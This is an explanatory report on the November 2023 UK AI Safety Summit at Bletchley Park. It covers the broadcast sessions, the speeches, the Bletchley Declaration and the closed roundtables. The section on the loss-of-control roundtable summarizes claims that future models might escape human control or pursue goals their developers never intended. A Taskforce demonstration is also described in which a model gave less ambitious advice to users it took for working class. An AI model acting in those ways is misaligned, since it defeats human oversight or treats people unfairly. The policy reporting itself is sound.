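# The UK AI Safety Summit livestreams from Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023

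## The summit and which parts of it the public could watch

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, the first global summit on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Bletchley Park, now a museum north of London, was the base of Britain's codebreakers in the Second World War, including the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Representatives of 28 governments met there with AI companies, academics and campaigners, and on the first morning they published the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on the technology's risks and opportunities. The public could watch the opening speeches, a session at the end of the first day in which the chairs of the discussions reported back, and the closing press conference by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. The discussions themselves were closed to the public.

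### Why Sunak called it

OpenAI had released ChatGPT almost a year before the summit. Perrigo (2023), in TIME's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, credits the chatbot's popularity with reviving the formerly niche idea that AI could one day threaten humanity's existence, and with pushing governments to consider regulation. Sunak's own reason, given in his closing statement, was that every wave of new technology brings "new fears and new dangers" and that leaders have a responsibility to address them, however difficult that is (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). In a speech at the Royal Society a week earlier, he had named dangers including biochemical weapons, cyber-attacks, disinformation and, in what he called the most unlikely but extreme cases, a complete loss of human control over AI (*Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*).

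In the summer, Sunak had also spoken of making the UK the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", as LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak’s AI safety summit* recalled. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) treats that ambition as the purpose of the summit. The government also had commercial aims. On the eve of the summit, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities, because a frightened public would not adopt it. Perrigo saw the government trying to balance warning about AI with courting the companies that build it.

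### Frontier AI and the five objectives

The summit's subject was "frontier AI". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) defines it as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Most of these are foundation models, which developers train on broad data at large scale and then adapt to many uses. The definition sets no threshold for computing power or test scores, so a model that counted as frontier AI in November 2023 stops counting when newer models surpass it.

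Within that field, the two risks the government chose were misuse, such as using a model to help mount a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems meant to be aligned with human values. Narrow systems, built for a single task, were also in scope if their capabilities were dangerous enough. The government preferred to leave misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing international and national processes.

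The programme was broader than that. One of its eight first-day roundtables covered election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Perrigo that the scope appeared to have shifted late in the process to include such nearer-term harms. If so, it shifted at least two weeks before the summit, since the programme of 16 October already lists that roundtable.

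The government had published five objectives on 4 September:

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action
2. a process for further international collaboration on frontier AI safety
3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
4. areas for joint safety research, including the evaluation of models' capabilities and new standards
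5. a showcase of how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world

None of the five objectives includes a rule, a deadline or a test of success, which made it easy to report progress on all of them. The UK government reported progress twice, first in its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) and a week later in a written statement published by UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Both documents combine the first objective with the second and the third with the fourth, so readers cannot always tell which result relates to which objective.

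### Who came

Sources give attendance figures ranging from around 100 to more than 150. In early October, Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, wrote on X that there would be around 100 attendees, given the small venue and the wish for a tight focus, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The UK government repeated that limit in its introduction. After the summit, UKTN's *AI Safety Summit: Four takeaways from Bletchley Park* (2023) also gave a figure of around 100 guests. The UK government's Chair's Summary gives approximately 150 representatives over the two days, and a speech later in November, transcribed by Brookings (2023), gives "more than 150".

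The higher number is more likely to be right. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists 27 governments besides the host, 46 academic and civil-society bodies, 40 companies and industry groups, and seven multilateral organisations. That makes 120 delegations, so even one person from each would have taken the total past 100. The list also explains why TIME counted 27 governments when 28 countries backed the Declaration, since TIME's figure leaves out the UK.

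Half of the 40 industry bodies were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). China sent a vice-minister, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent were on the attendee list. Joe Biden and Emmanuel Macron did not attend, and Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attended.

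### The programme, session by session

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: day 1 and 2 programme* (2023) lists the sessions but does not mark which ones the public would see. Other sources give most of that information.

The first day began with the opening plenary, which was broadcast. In *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together*, Schaake recalls going through security between 7 and 8 in the morning and waiting with the other guests until the programme started at 10:30. Donelan was to speak first, followed by representatives of countries "at the frontier of AI development" and the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team the UK had set up earlier that year to evaluate the most advanced models. The government had advertised a livestream of the keynote speeches as the last of three public-engagement events, after online question sessions with Clifford and Donelan. The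 Independent also ran video. Its page, *Speakers address global AI summit at Bletchley Park* (Browning, 2023), is timed at 09:40, before the speeches, and describes delegates arriving.

Delegates then split into four **closed** roundtables on risk: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society. Taskforce researchers were due to give demonstrations in the morning sessions, according to *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*. Four more **closed** roundtables followed in the afternoon, on what AI developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should each do. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit: Day one review* confirms that the press could not enter the roundtables.

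The programme next listed a panel on AI in education, then closing remarks by Donelan. The UK government's press release for the day, *Nations and AI experts convene for day one*, describes her remarks as addressed to delegates. Whether either item was streamed live is **unconfirmed**. The programme did not list the report-back session and said only that each roundtable's conclusions would be published in writing. However, Computer Weekly describes the chairs giving their accounts "in a livestream" at the end of the day, so this session was also **broadcast**.

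On the second day, Sunak met a small group of governments, companies and experts while Donelan met her international counterparts to agree next steps. Both meetings were closed. Sunak then held a press conference, and The Independent carried his statement on a video page titled *Sunak closes AI safety summit before meeting Elon Musk*. His conversation with Musk took place that evening, after the summit had ended, and was not part of the programme.

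Reporters also had access to a few appearances outside the summit sessions. Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of the AI company Inflection, held a press conference that Perrigo quotes, and Harris spoke at another on 2 November. UKTN also mentions a handful of short interviews and off-the-record briefings.

### What survives

Two government lists hold much of the written record. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) is the official event page, and its *Policy Updates* (2023), from the summit's website, dates the summit's documents, including the summaries of the second day's roundtables, which appeared on 3 November. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quotes at length from first-day remarks by the Chinese vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, and by Yi Zeng, who chaired a roundtable. DailyAI reproduces a post in which the AI company Anthropic links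 to the text of remarks its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave that afternoon on how the company decides when a model needs stronger safeguards. The subject matches that of the closed roundtable on responsible scaling, so his text may be a rare first-hand record of part of that discussion.

| Date | Session | Shown live? | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November | Opening plenary | Yes | Official text of Donelan's speech; video page at The Independent (Browning); quotations in ITPro and Computer Weekly; official recording unconfirmed |
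| 1 November | Four roundtables on risks | No | Written chairs' summaries |
| 1 November | Four roundtables on improving safety | No | Written chairs' summaries; probably Amodei's remarks |
| 1 November | Education panel and Donelan's closing remarks | Unconfirmed | Press release issued the same day, written in advance |
| 1 November | Report-back session | Yes | Quotations in Computer Weekly and ITPro; official recording unconfirmed |
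| 2 November | Sunak's meeting with governments, companies and experts | No | Chair's Summary; safety-testing statement |
| 2 November | Donelan's meeting with other ministers | No | Chair's Summary |
| 2 November | Sunak's closing press conference | Yes | Official text of his statement, without the questions; video page at The Independent; extracts in TIME's video; official recording unconfirmed |

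None of the three broadcast sessions has a confirmed official video page with a channel, title and running time. The government's event page offers documents, and the summit website's news page, *News & Media* (UK government, 2023), lists press releases, a speech and notes of Sunak's meetings with other leaders. A full recording may well exist elsewhere. The footage with a confirmed length is short and edited. TIME's video, which has the same title as Perrigo's article, runs for three and a half minutes and includes parts of Sunak's statement. Channel 4 News' *AI safety summit* (2023) is a seven-minute report from the first day.

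### How the kinds of record differ

The missing recordings matter most for the press conference, because a recording would include the questions, while the official text ends with Sunak's statement. Perrigo reports that Sunak did not explain how that day's agreement on testing new models differed, if at all, from the access three companies had already promised in June. The official text does not show that there was any doubt about this.

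Texts can also differ from what a speaker said. Governments often release speeches "as prepared for delivery", and speakers then cut or add material. In the official version, Sunak refers to "social harms like bias and misinformation"; a news report, *Rishi Sunak declares achievements of AI summit ‘will tip the balance’*, quotes him as saying "social harms to things like bias and misinformation". The difference is trivial, but without the recording it is impossible to know whether Sunak strayed from his script or the reporter misheard him. Automatic transcripts are worse, and the one attached to TIME's video has "the nature of Polar Express" where Sunak spoke of the nature of all those risks.

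Donelan's speech is not labelled as a script or a transcript, but it reads more like a transcript. She calls the debate about AI's risks "very robust" twice in a row, as people do when talking, and one word is in square brackets, which usually mark an editor's correction. The official page does contain a mistake, however. A banner lists the November 2023 speech under Boris Johnson's government, which ended in 2022.

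The summaries need the most caution because someone chose what to include. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries, 1 November* (2023) presents points "discussed with the Chairs" of each roundtable, and the UK issued it as host of the summit rather than as a statement of its own policy. The Chair's Summary reflects the host's views more. By its own description, it gives a non-exhaustive overview of themes and includes points that are priorities for the UK. It also rarely attributes points to anyone. For example, it records a suggestion that governments might, in some circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, but doesn't identify who proposed this or who objected.

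## The opening plenary, the national statements and the Bletchley Declaration

The opening plenary left the fullest written record of the three sessions the public could watch. Official texts exist for two of the speeches, and reporters quoted from several others. A recording was probably online within days, since *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023) links its mention of the plenary to a YouTube video. Whether the government posted that video is unconfirmed.

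### Donelan's speech

Donelan began by telling the delegates that the release of ChatGPT was "a Sputnik moment in humanity's history", comparing it to the Soviet satellite that startled the United States in 1957. She said progress in AI had surprised governments in the same way, but recalled that Sputnik also set off the advances that took people to the Moon. She said AI might free workers from tedious tasks and help scientists defeat diseases like cancer, but might also put more "unaccountable power" into the hands of a few. She did not want to leave safety to private companies alone.

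Donelan then went through the four risk themes of the morning's roundtables, from global security to AI's integration into society. She said some of these risks were already harming people, but conceded that the existence of others was "more contentious and polarizing". She answered the sceptics by quoting the mathematician I. J. Good, who worked with Turing at Bletchley: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." She hoped the summit would move the debate from speculation towards evidence.

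Near the end of her remarks, Donelan cited the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. She said that governments had agreed it within two years of the discovery of the hole in the ozone layer, and that it had changed how companies behaved. But the 1987 Protocol is a binding treaty with a timetable for cutting the production of named chemicals, while the Declaration she was presenting was not binding and had no such timetable. Scientists had also measured the ozone hole, whereas the head of the government's AI research team was about to tell the same audience that nobody knew how large the danger from AI was.

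### Hogarth and the King

Ian Hogarth, the entrepreneur who chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, linked the uncertainty to computing power. According to Computer Weekly, he said that the computing power used for AI had grown by a factor of 10 million in ten years, which works out at a doubling about every five months. Some experts feared that uncontrolled advances would have catastrophic consequences, and Hogarth worried that progress would outrun society's ability to protect itself. He said that no one in the room knew "how or if" the next jumps in computing power would produce new capabilities or harms, and Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, quotes him describing the lack of understanding as "quite striking".

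He argued for acting anyway, without relying on a forecast. He pointed out that powerful technologies always raise the question of how to make them safe, which is why drug makers run clinical trials and governments regulate nuclear power.

King Charles sent a video message he had recorded at Buckingham Palace before a state visit to Kenya. Elston (2023), in *King warns of urgent need to 'combat significant risks of powerful AI'*, quotes him likening AI to electricity, the splitting of the atom and even the harnessing of fire, a comparison he credited to "many of the greatest thinkers of our age". He mentioned models that might surpass human understanding, but the duties he listed were more immediate: to protect people's privacy and livelihoods, keep democracies secure and share the benefits. He wanted governments to approach AI's risks with the urgency and unity he saw in their work on climate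 change.

### The national statements

Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, gave the most specific statement. Her prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), describes an American approach that combines voluntary promises from companies with reporting requirements. Two days earlier, Biden had signed an executive order under which her department would ask frontier developers to disclose their safety and cybersecurity measures, including "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She then announced that the United States would create its own AI Safety Institute at NIST, the federal standards agency. It would have a consortium of outside partners and a formal partnership with the British institute. She drew a comparison with the nuclear age, when rival superpowers cooperated on "global mechanisms of assurance".

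She departed from her prepared text in places. In that text, nations seek global solutions even as they "compete vigorously", but Bloomberg quotes a blunter line, "we will compete as nations". DW's *AI summit in UK seeks global consensus on mitigating risk* (2023) also reports that she warned academics and companies in the audience that she would probably call on them to join the consortium, a remark missing from the official text.

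Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, shared the stage with her. The Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) took its headline from his speech and reported that China was willing to talk to all sides about regulation. Wu wanted developing countries to have a larger say in governing AI, a point that *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), from the state news agency Xinhua, also put near the top. ITPro quotes him asking for AI technologies to be "available to the public under open-source terms". He also said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Henshall and Gordon that this last remark alluded to American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. The United States had tightened those restrictions on 17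 October, two weeks before the summit.

Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, asked for "smart regulations combined with voluntary commitments". Data Center Dynamics reports that she expected new EU rules on generative AI as early as 6 December and urged other countries to adopt the G7's newly agreed voluntary code. She called the choice between present and future dangers "a false debate", because rules written for today's risks would also help with the less certain ones.

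Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's minister of state for electronics and IT, used social media as a warning. In his speech, reported in ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023), he said governments had allowed "innovation to get ahead of regulation", which led to toxicity, misinformation and the weaponisation of the internet. He wanted platforms to be accountable for the harm they cause users, and a coalition of nations, rather than one or two countries, to shape the rules. Donelan had called for AI as a force for good, and Chandrasekhar was the only speaker to tease the host about such wording, saying he didn't understand phrases like "AI for good" and asking whether there was an AI for bad.

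Nigeria's digital economy minister, Bosun Tijani, spoke mostly about opportunity. Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'* quotes him on AI's potential to give everyone access to "insights and intelligence for global development", provided it was developed safely, ethically and inclusively. In a written statement carried by Arise News' *28 countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI*, he said policymakers had to ensure that Nigeria shared in the value AI creates. For France and South Korea, the British press release includes only comments from spokespeople, not the plenary speeches.

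These governments all favoured cooperation but disagreed about how soon to write rules. Jourová and Chandrasekhar wanted them early, Raimondo offered reporting requirements, and Sunak had said a week before that countries "shouldn't be in a rush to regulate". They disagreed more deeply about access to the technology. Wu wanted open release, while Raimondo wanted every country to help keep dangerous AI out of "the wrong hands". No policy could fully satisfy both, because it is hard to keep a model from particular people once anyone can download it.

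### Did Washington upstage the host?

Sunak had announced what he called "the world's first AI Safety Institute" on 26 October, in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). Six days later, Raimondo announced a second such institute at the summit. The same day, Kamala Harris gave a speech on AI at the US embassy in London and met some of the summit's guests, who left Bletchley early to see her. DW reports that she mentioned the summit only in passing.

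ITPro, under the heading "Stealing Britain's thunder", accused the Americans of using the event to promote a domestic agenda. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United States "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing insensitive. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford policy fellow and former member of the European Parliament who was in the audience, remembered "a little bit of surprise" at Raimondo's announcement and wondered why the two countries didn't simply work together.

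The British government probably knew about the institute beforehand. A British official told Bloomberg that the US government had shared its plans months earlier and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. Officials have a reason to say so afterwards, but the partnership in Raimondo's prepared text would have been hard to arrange without the British government's knowledge. Harris's speech caused more irritation. A source in the technology department told Reuters that the government "would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early".

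James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, rejected the charge altogether. "This isn't about hoarding, this is about sharing," he told Perrigo. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, offered a better defence in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, arguing that a more confident country would have taken credit for prompting a superpower to act. The announcement drew away some of the attention Sunak wanted, but it also gave his institute a partner. Raimondo and Donelan signed a memorandum between the two institutes in 2024, and in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, Raimondo called it the culmination of her Bletchley commitment.

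### What the Declaration contains

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is just over two pages long. It begins with AI's benefits, then turns to its risks in daily life, where AI is already used in areas such as housing, employment, health and justice. The governments list human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy among the matters that need attention, along with AI's capacity to generate deceptive content, and call all of these issues "critically important".

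The governments then turn to frontier AI. They name two sources of danger, deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, and say they are especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. In the declaration's best-known sentence, they write that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and attribute that potential to the models' most significant capabilities. They give no probability or date and do not define "catastrophic". The declaration does not mention human extinction or an AI takeover.

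The Bletchley Declaration says that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". It also encourages them to be open, as is "context-appropriate", about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities, but nobody is responsible for deciding what "context-appropriate" means. The Declaration is not binding, so a company that ignored it and released a model without testing would not break any rule.

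The governments set themselves two main tasks:

- to identify shared risks and build a scientific understanding of them
- to develop risk-based policies in their own countries, cooperating "as appropriate"

In the Bletchley Declaration, the countries also say that national approaches may differ, resolve to support an international network of safety research, and promise to keep talking. The only date it gives is 2024, when they hope to meet again. The declaration does not require testing before a model is released, set a threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous, or provide for inspectors or penalties. It also does not mention military AI or open-source release.

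The list at the end of the declaration names 28 countries and the European Union. Henshall and Gordon wrote of 29 countries, which counts the EU as one, and DW wrote of more than 50 nations, which is wrong. The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), includes the EU among the 28 in its first bullet point but counts it separately further down. New Zealand joined in October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries plus the EU.

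Henshall and Gordon also say the countries signed after the plenary. That is unlikely, because Donelan told delegates in her speech that their governments had agreed the text before arriving and that it had come out that morning. The national statements and closed roundtables therefore could not have changed it.

### Was agreement between the US and China an achievement in itself?

China's presence was disputed before the summit began. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, criticised the invitation, and Sunak replied that no serious AI strategy could leave out a leading AI power. But Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said it "might not be appropriate for China to join" certain sessions for like-minded countries, according to Meyer (2023) in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*. China apparently took part in more of the summit than that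 suggested. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, write in the University of Southampton's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* that Wu attended the closed government meetings on the second day, which nobody acknowledged publicly at the time.

Hall and Ray call it a remarkable feat to have brought China, the EU and the United States together when they agreed on so little else. Martin argues that excluding China would not have slowed its AI development, and that rules without China's signature would not be truly global. Drexel told Henshall and Gordon that anyone who thought the United States and China were coming together on AI was overlooking the broader conflict, since Washington had declared "something close to economic war on China" through its chip controls.

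The Declaration supports Drexel on one important point. It contains no commitment on open-source models or chip exports, and he had identified open release and access to technology as signs of tension in Wu's speech. Agreement was possible partly because the drafters left out the hardest subjects, but it still has some value. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated while remaining enemies. Drexel answered that American diplomats often find that China puts its wider rivalry with the United States ahead of common interests, such as the climate.

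Some Chinese scientists wanted to go further than either government. Meyer cites a Financial Times report that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures against existential risk. Beijing also gained something from the Declaration. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, the former diplomat Fu Ying later listed China's signature among its contributions to AI governance. Getting both powers to sign a statement that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm was a real achievement, but neither had to change a policy to do so.

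### Was the Declaration too vague to matter?

"This declaration isn't going to have any real impact on how AI is regulated," Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro. She thought the EU's coming AI Act, Biden's executive order and the G7 code all had more substance. The text supports her view on regulation, since it explicitly allows each country to take its own approach. Unlike the Declaration, the order and the Act also had a government or a union of governments with the power to enforce them.

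Meyer found few firm commitments either and called the document mostly a snapshot of how governments then understood AI. But he thought it was a solid start, given that rivals with different legal systems had to agree on every line and that few people had treated the subject as a serious threat a year earlier. Martin blamed the word "summit" for some of the disappointment, because Europeans associate it with leaders haggling until 4am over a legally binding text. He thought Bletchley was closer to a conference.

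The Declaration's one practical use was to commit governments to a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The UK government's Chair's Summary presents the State of the Science report, which ministers backed the next day, as building on that commitment. The Declaration had less influence on governments' priorities. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Adan, September 2025) describes a growing tension between safety and innovation in the shifting rhetoric of later summits. Governments could change their emphasis without breaking the Declaration's commitments because its text already included "pro-innovation" governance.

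### Did speculative risks crowd out present harms?

Trade unions and civil society groups called the summit a "missed opportunity", Computer Weekly reported, partly because it focused on speculative future risks and excluded workers while giving big technology companies a prominent place. The Royal Society (2023) raised a similar but milder concern, warning that hype could distract from privacy, biased decision-making and misinformation, and a University of Cambridge commentary made much the same point about extreme risks. After the summit, the Royal Society and three other national academies called for immediate and longer-term concerns to be worked on together in *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (Academy of Medical Sciences, 2023).

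Martin based the worry on a precedent. He argued that governments had prepared in good faith for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, and meanwhile neglected the ordinary software flaws behind large-scale data theft and daily disruption. Because effort is finite, his objection holds even if the extreme risks are real. Hall and Ray also suspected a political motive, since 27 countries may find it easier to unite around distant, nebulous dangers than around disinformation or copyright.

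Two critics of the industry's influence were more positive about the result. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told Perrigo that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation", but she took from the Declaration that governments need to deal with near-term harms and that these are connected to the long-term ones. Schaake, who is concerned about companies' power, said the programme gave "a lot of room" to discrimination, disinformation and threats to democracy.

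The Declaration supports Kak in that it recognises everyday harms, giving them a full paragraph before it turns to frontier risks. But both tasks in its work programme belong to an agenda "for addressing frontier AI risk", and the governments mostly leave bias, privacy and fairness to existing international bodies. So the unions were wrong if they meant that the summit ignored present harms, but right that it planned less work on them.

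Jobs received the least attention. The Declaration mentions employment only as a field where AI is already in use, and Schaake recalled that job losses barely came up at the summit. Musk publicly predicted them that evening in his conversation with Sunak.

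## The closed roundtables and what was published in place of recordings

After the opening plenary, delegates went into the eight closed roundtables, and more closed meetings followed on the second day. No recording or transcript of these sessions is known to be public, though the government may have made one for its own use. Readers have to piece together what happened from the report-back session, the chairs' summaries, the Chair's Summary of the whole summit, and participants' accounts.

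### The eight roundtables of 1 November

The UK government published a few points from each roundtable the same day. Four roundtables in the morning were about risks, and four in the afternoon were about responses.

| Subject | Chair | One of the published points |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's industry minister | GPT-4 and its equivalents make attacks slightly easier for less skilled attackers |
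| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Nobody can withdraw a dangerous open model after its release |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister | Even a pause in some development may be suitable |
| Integration into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford | Known frontier AI threatens democracy and human rights |
| AI developers | Michelle Donelan, UK technology secretary | Companies must improve their safety policies in months, not years |
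| National policymakers | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Regulation can drive innovation |
| International community | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Countries should coordinate how they evaluate models |
| Scientists | Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser | AI needs new designs that are safe from the start, with off switches that nobody can remove |

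Delegates also saw research that the public did not. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative, and Emran Mian, a senior official in Donelan's department, gave evidence to MPs on 8 November. In the transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), both men describe presentations by the Frontier AI Taskforce that opened each roundtable. In one demonstration, a model gave less ambitious advice when a question's wording suggested that the person asking was working class. Mian admitted that much of the research had not been peer reviewed. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked for the presentations, in private if necessary, and Mian promised her a response.

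### The smaller meetings of 2 November

Ministers held three roundtables on the second day, and the UK government published summaries of them on 3 November. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, chaired a discussion of priorities up to 2028. Donelan chaired one on next steps, where some ministers worried about deepfakes in the following year's elections. She and James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, chaired the third, which was almost entirely about AI's benefits, such as translation and fraud detection.

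Sunak chaired a separate session on testing new models. Instead of a summary, the UK government published a statement of outcomes. *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries, the EU and the AI companies that took part. China is not listed, and Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, asked Clifford whether it had refused to sign. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that there had been no disagreement, because the session was always meant for "like-minded" countries. He argued that the planned testing was intrusive, that it depended on long-standing security cooperation, and that Chinese and western AI companies did not serve each other's markets. He also confirmed Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray's account that China had taken part in the ministers' discussions that day.

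### What the chairs said on the livestream

The report-back session was the closest the public came to the roundtables. Computer Weekly quotes three of the chairs. McLean said scientists needed "epistemic modesty" because so much about AI was uncertain. Her group would publish a list of open research questions, including many social ones. She left inclusivity until last because she thought it mattered most, and she wanted decision-makers to hear the public rather than merely consult it. Cuéllar warned against AI becoming "a province in the Global North". Donelan reported a consensus that trusted outside organisations should run the benchmarks used to determine risk.

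The livestream and the written summaries do not always match. Computer Weekly paraphrased McLean as placing the burden of proving safety on suppliers and the scientific community, while the published summary places it on vendors alone and has scientists design the tests. The difference affects whether a company would have to prove its own product safe or could share that work with academics. A recording would show whether McLean or the reporter blurred the distinction.

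On 28 November, McLean told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that her panel had concluded AI safety research "needs to become seriously scientific", with results that other researchers can reproduce (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She said reproducibility was not yet a tradition in the field. The published points include a general call for the scientific method but do not mention reproducibility.

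Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* quotes Schaake's feedback on the need for better evaluations in exactly the same words as the written summary. Either she read the text aloud or the reporter copied it from the government's page, so the quotation is not an independent check on the summary.

### The loss-of-control roundtable

As host of the summit, the government issued all the chairs' summaries, and none of them attributes a view to a named participant. Many of the points begin with "we need", where "we" could mean the chair, most of the room or everyone in it. This ambiguity matters particularly in the summary of Teo's roundtable, which contains the most drastic idea to come out of the two days.

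According to the summary, current systems are fairly easy to control because they need human prompting, usually fail at plans that unfold over time, and can do little in the real world. Future models will probably improve in all three respects and might consider actions their developers never intended. The summary rules out existential risk from current models and says it is unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially escapes human control. But there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models that people misused or failed to control, or whose goals differed from what their developers intended.

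The next point is that more substantive action "may be suitable" in the near term. This could include greater restrictions on "some aspects of frontier AI development", or potentially even a pause in them, while people continued to enjoy existing AI. Its success would depend on governments being able to stop "bad actors" from getting around it.

The summary doesn't identify who suggested a pause, who objected or how many people agreed. The proviso about bad actors might have come from a supporter trying to make the idea workable or from an opponent who thought it unworkable. "Some aspects" could mean all larger training runs or only research into particular abilities. The summary also gives no length for a pause and no event that would trigger one. By comparison, an open letter in March had asked for a six-month pause, and protesters from the campaign group Pause AI stood outside the gates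 calling for a halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4.

Press coverage doesn't make up for the lack of recordings. DW's *AI* (2023) reported that delegates had discussed a pause, but it attributed this to the British government's own statement. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the think tank CSIS, overstates the published summary by saying that delegates "resolved" to specify which decisions people should never leave to AI. The summary states only that such decisions exist and that society needs to work out how to avoid relying too much on AI.

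### What the companies said about stopping

Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Inflection, discussed a pause publicly at a press conference during the summit. Perrigo reported that Suleyman disagreed with those who wanted to stop training the next generation of models. He saw no evidence that models of GPT-4's size posed any significant catastrophic harm. But he expected models to become 10, 100 and then 1,000 times larger over the next three or four years, and he thought the industry would have to consider a pause "very seriously" at some point in the next five years. His timeline was longer than the summary's, which places action in the near term. His remarks show that a leading developer was willing to consider a pause, but not that he raised the idea in Teo's roundtable or attended it.

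In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive described a policy close to a conditional pause for a single company. He said Anthropic tests its models at regular intervals as it increases their computing power. If a model shows certain dangerous abilities, the company will not release it or train more powerful ones until specified safeguards are in place. He compared the problem to building cars when any new model might suddenly gain a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. He presented the policy as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it.

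Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told Computer Weekly that the companies admitted to making products without knowing exactly what those products were doing. She said their safety policies sounded "very nice" but reminded her of schoolchildren marking their own homework. She also said the companies wanted more time for testing before governments regulated, yet wanted to release products early because only ordinary users could test them properly. She left convinced that governments should regulate as fast as they could.

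Unlike the official summaries, her account comes from a named witness, gives some idea of who took which side, and describes an argument that changed, or at least hardened, somebody's view. It is still one minister's paraphrase, and she did not say which companies she meant. Amodei's text supports her main point, since he too said that nobody could predict when a model would acquire a specific skill.

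### The stronger ideas in the Chair's Summary

On 2 November the UK government published its account of the whole summit, with eight items under the heading of "more ambitious policies" for later meetings. Five are recognisable proposals:

- put companies' voluntary commitments on a legal or regulatory footing
- in some circumstances, require proof that a model is safe before anyone deploys it, either now or once models reach certain capabilities
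- let governments test models early in training, and develop tools to forecast what a model will be able to do before training starts
- set standards for how often a machine may fail or surprise its users
- test models in the settings where people use them, with an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure

The other three items (open-source models, election interference and fair access) are subjects for discussion more than policies. None of the eight has a deadline or anyone responsible for it. The wording gives some sense of how much support a proposal had. "Multiple participants" wanted legal commitments, whereas proof of safety is introduced only with "it was suggested".

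At least two people at the summit publicly favoured a version of that proof. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who would lead the State of the Science report, told DW that companies should have to demonstrate safety before being allowed to build a model. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute argued against wide release of any system that had not been shown to address its risks. *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023) also includes her warning to government leaders and company executives that the push for ever larger models strengthened the few firms that control chips, cloud computing and data.

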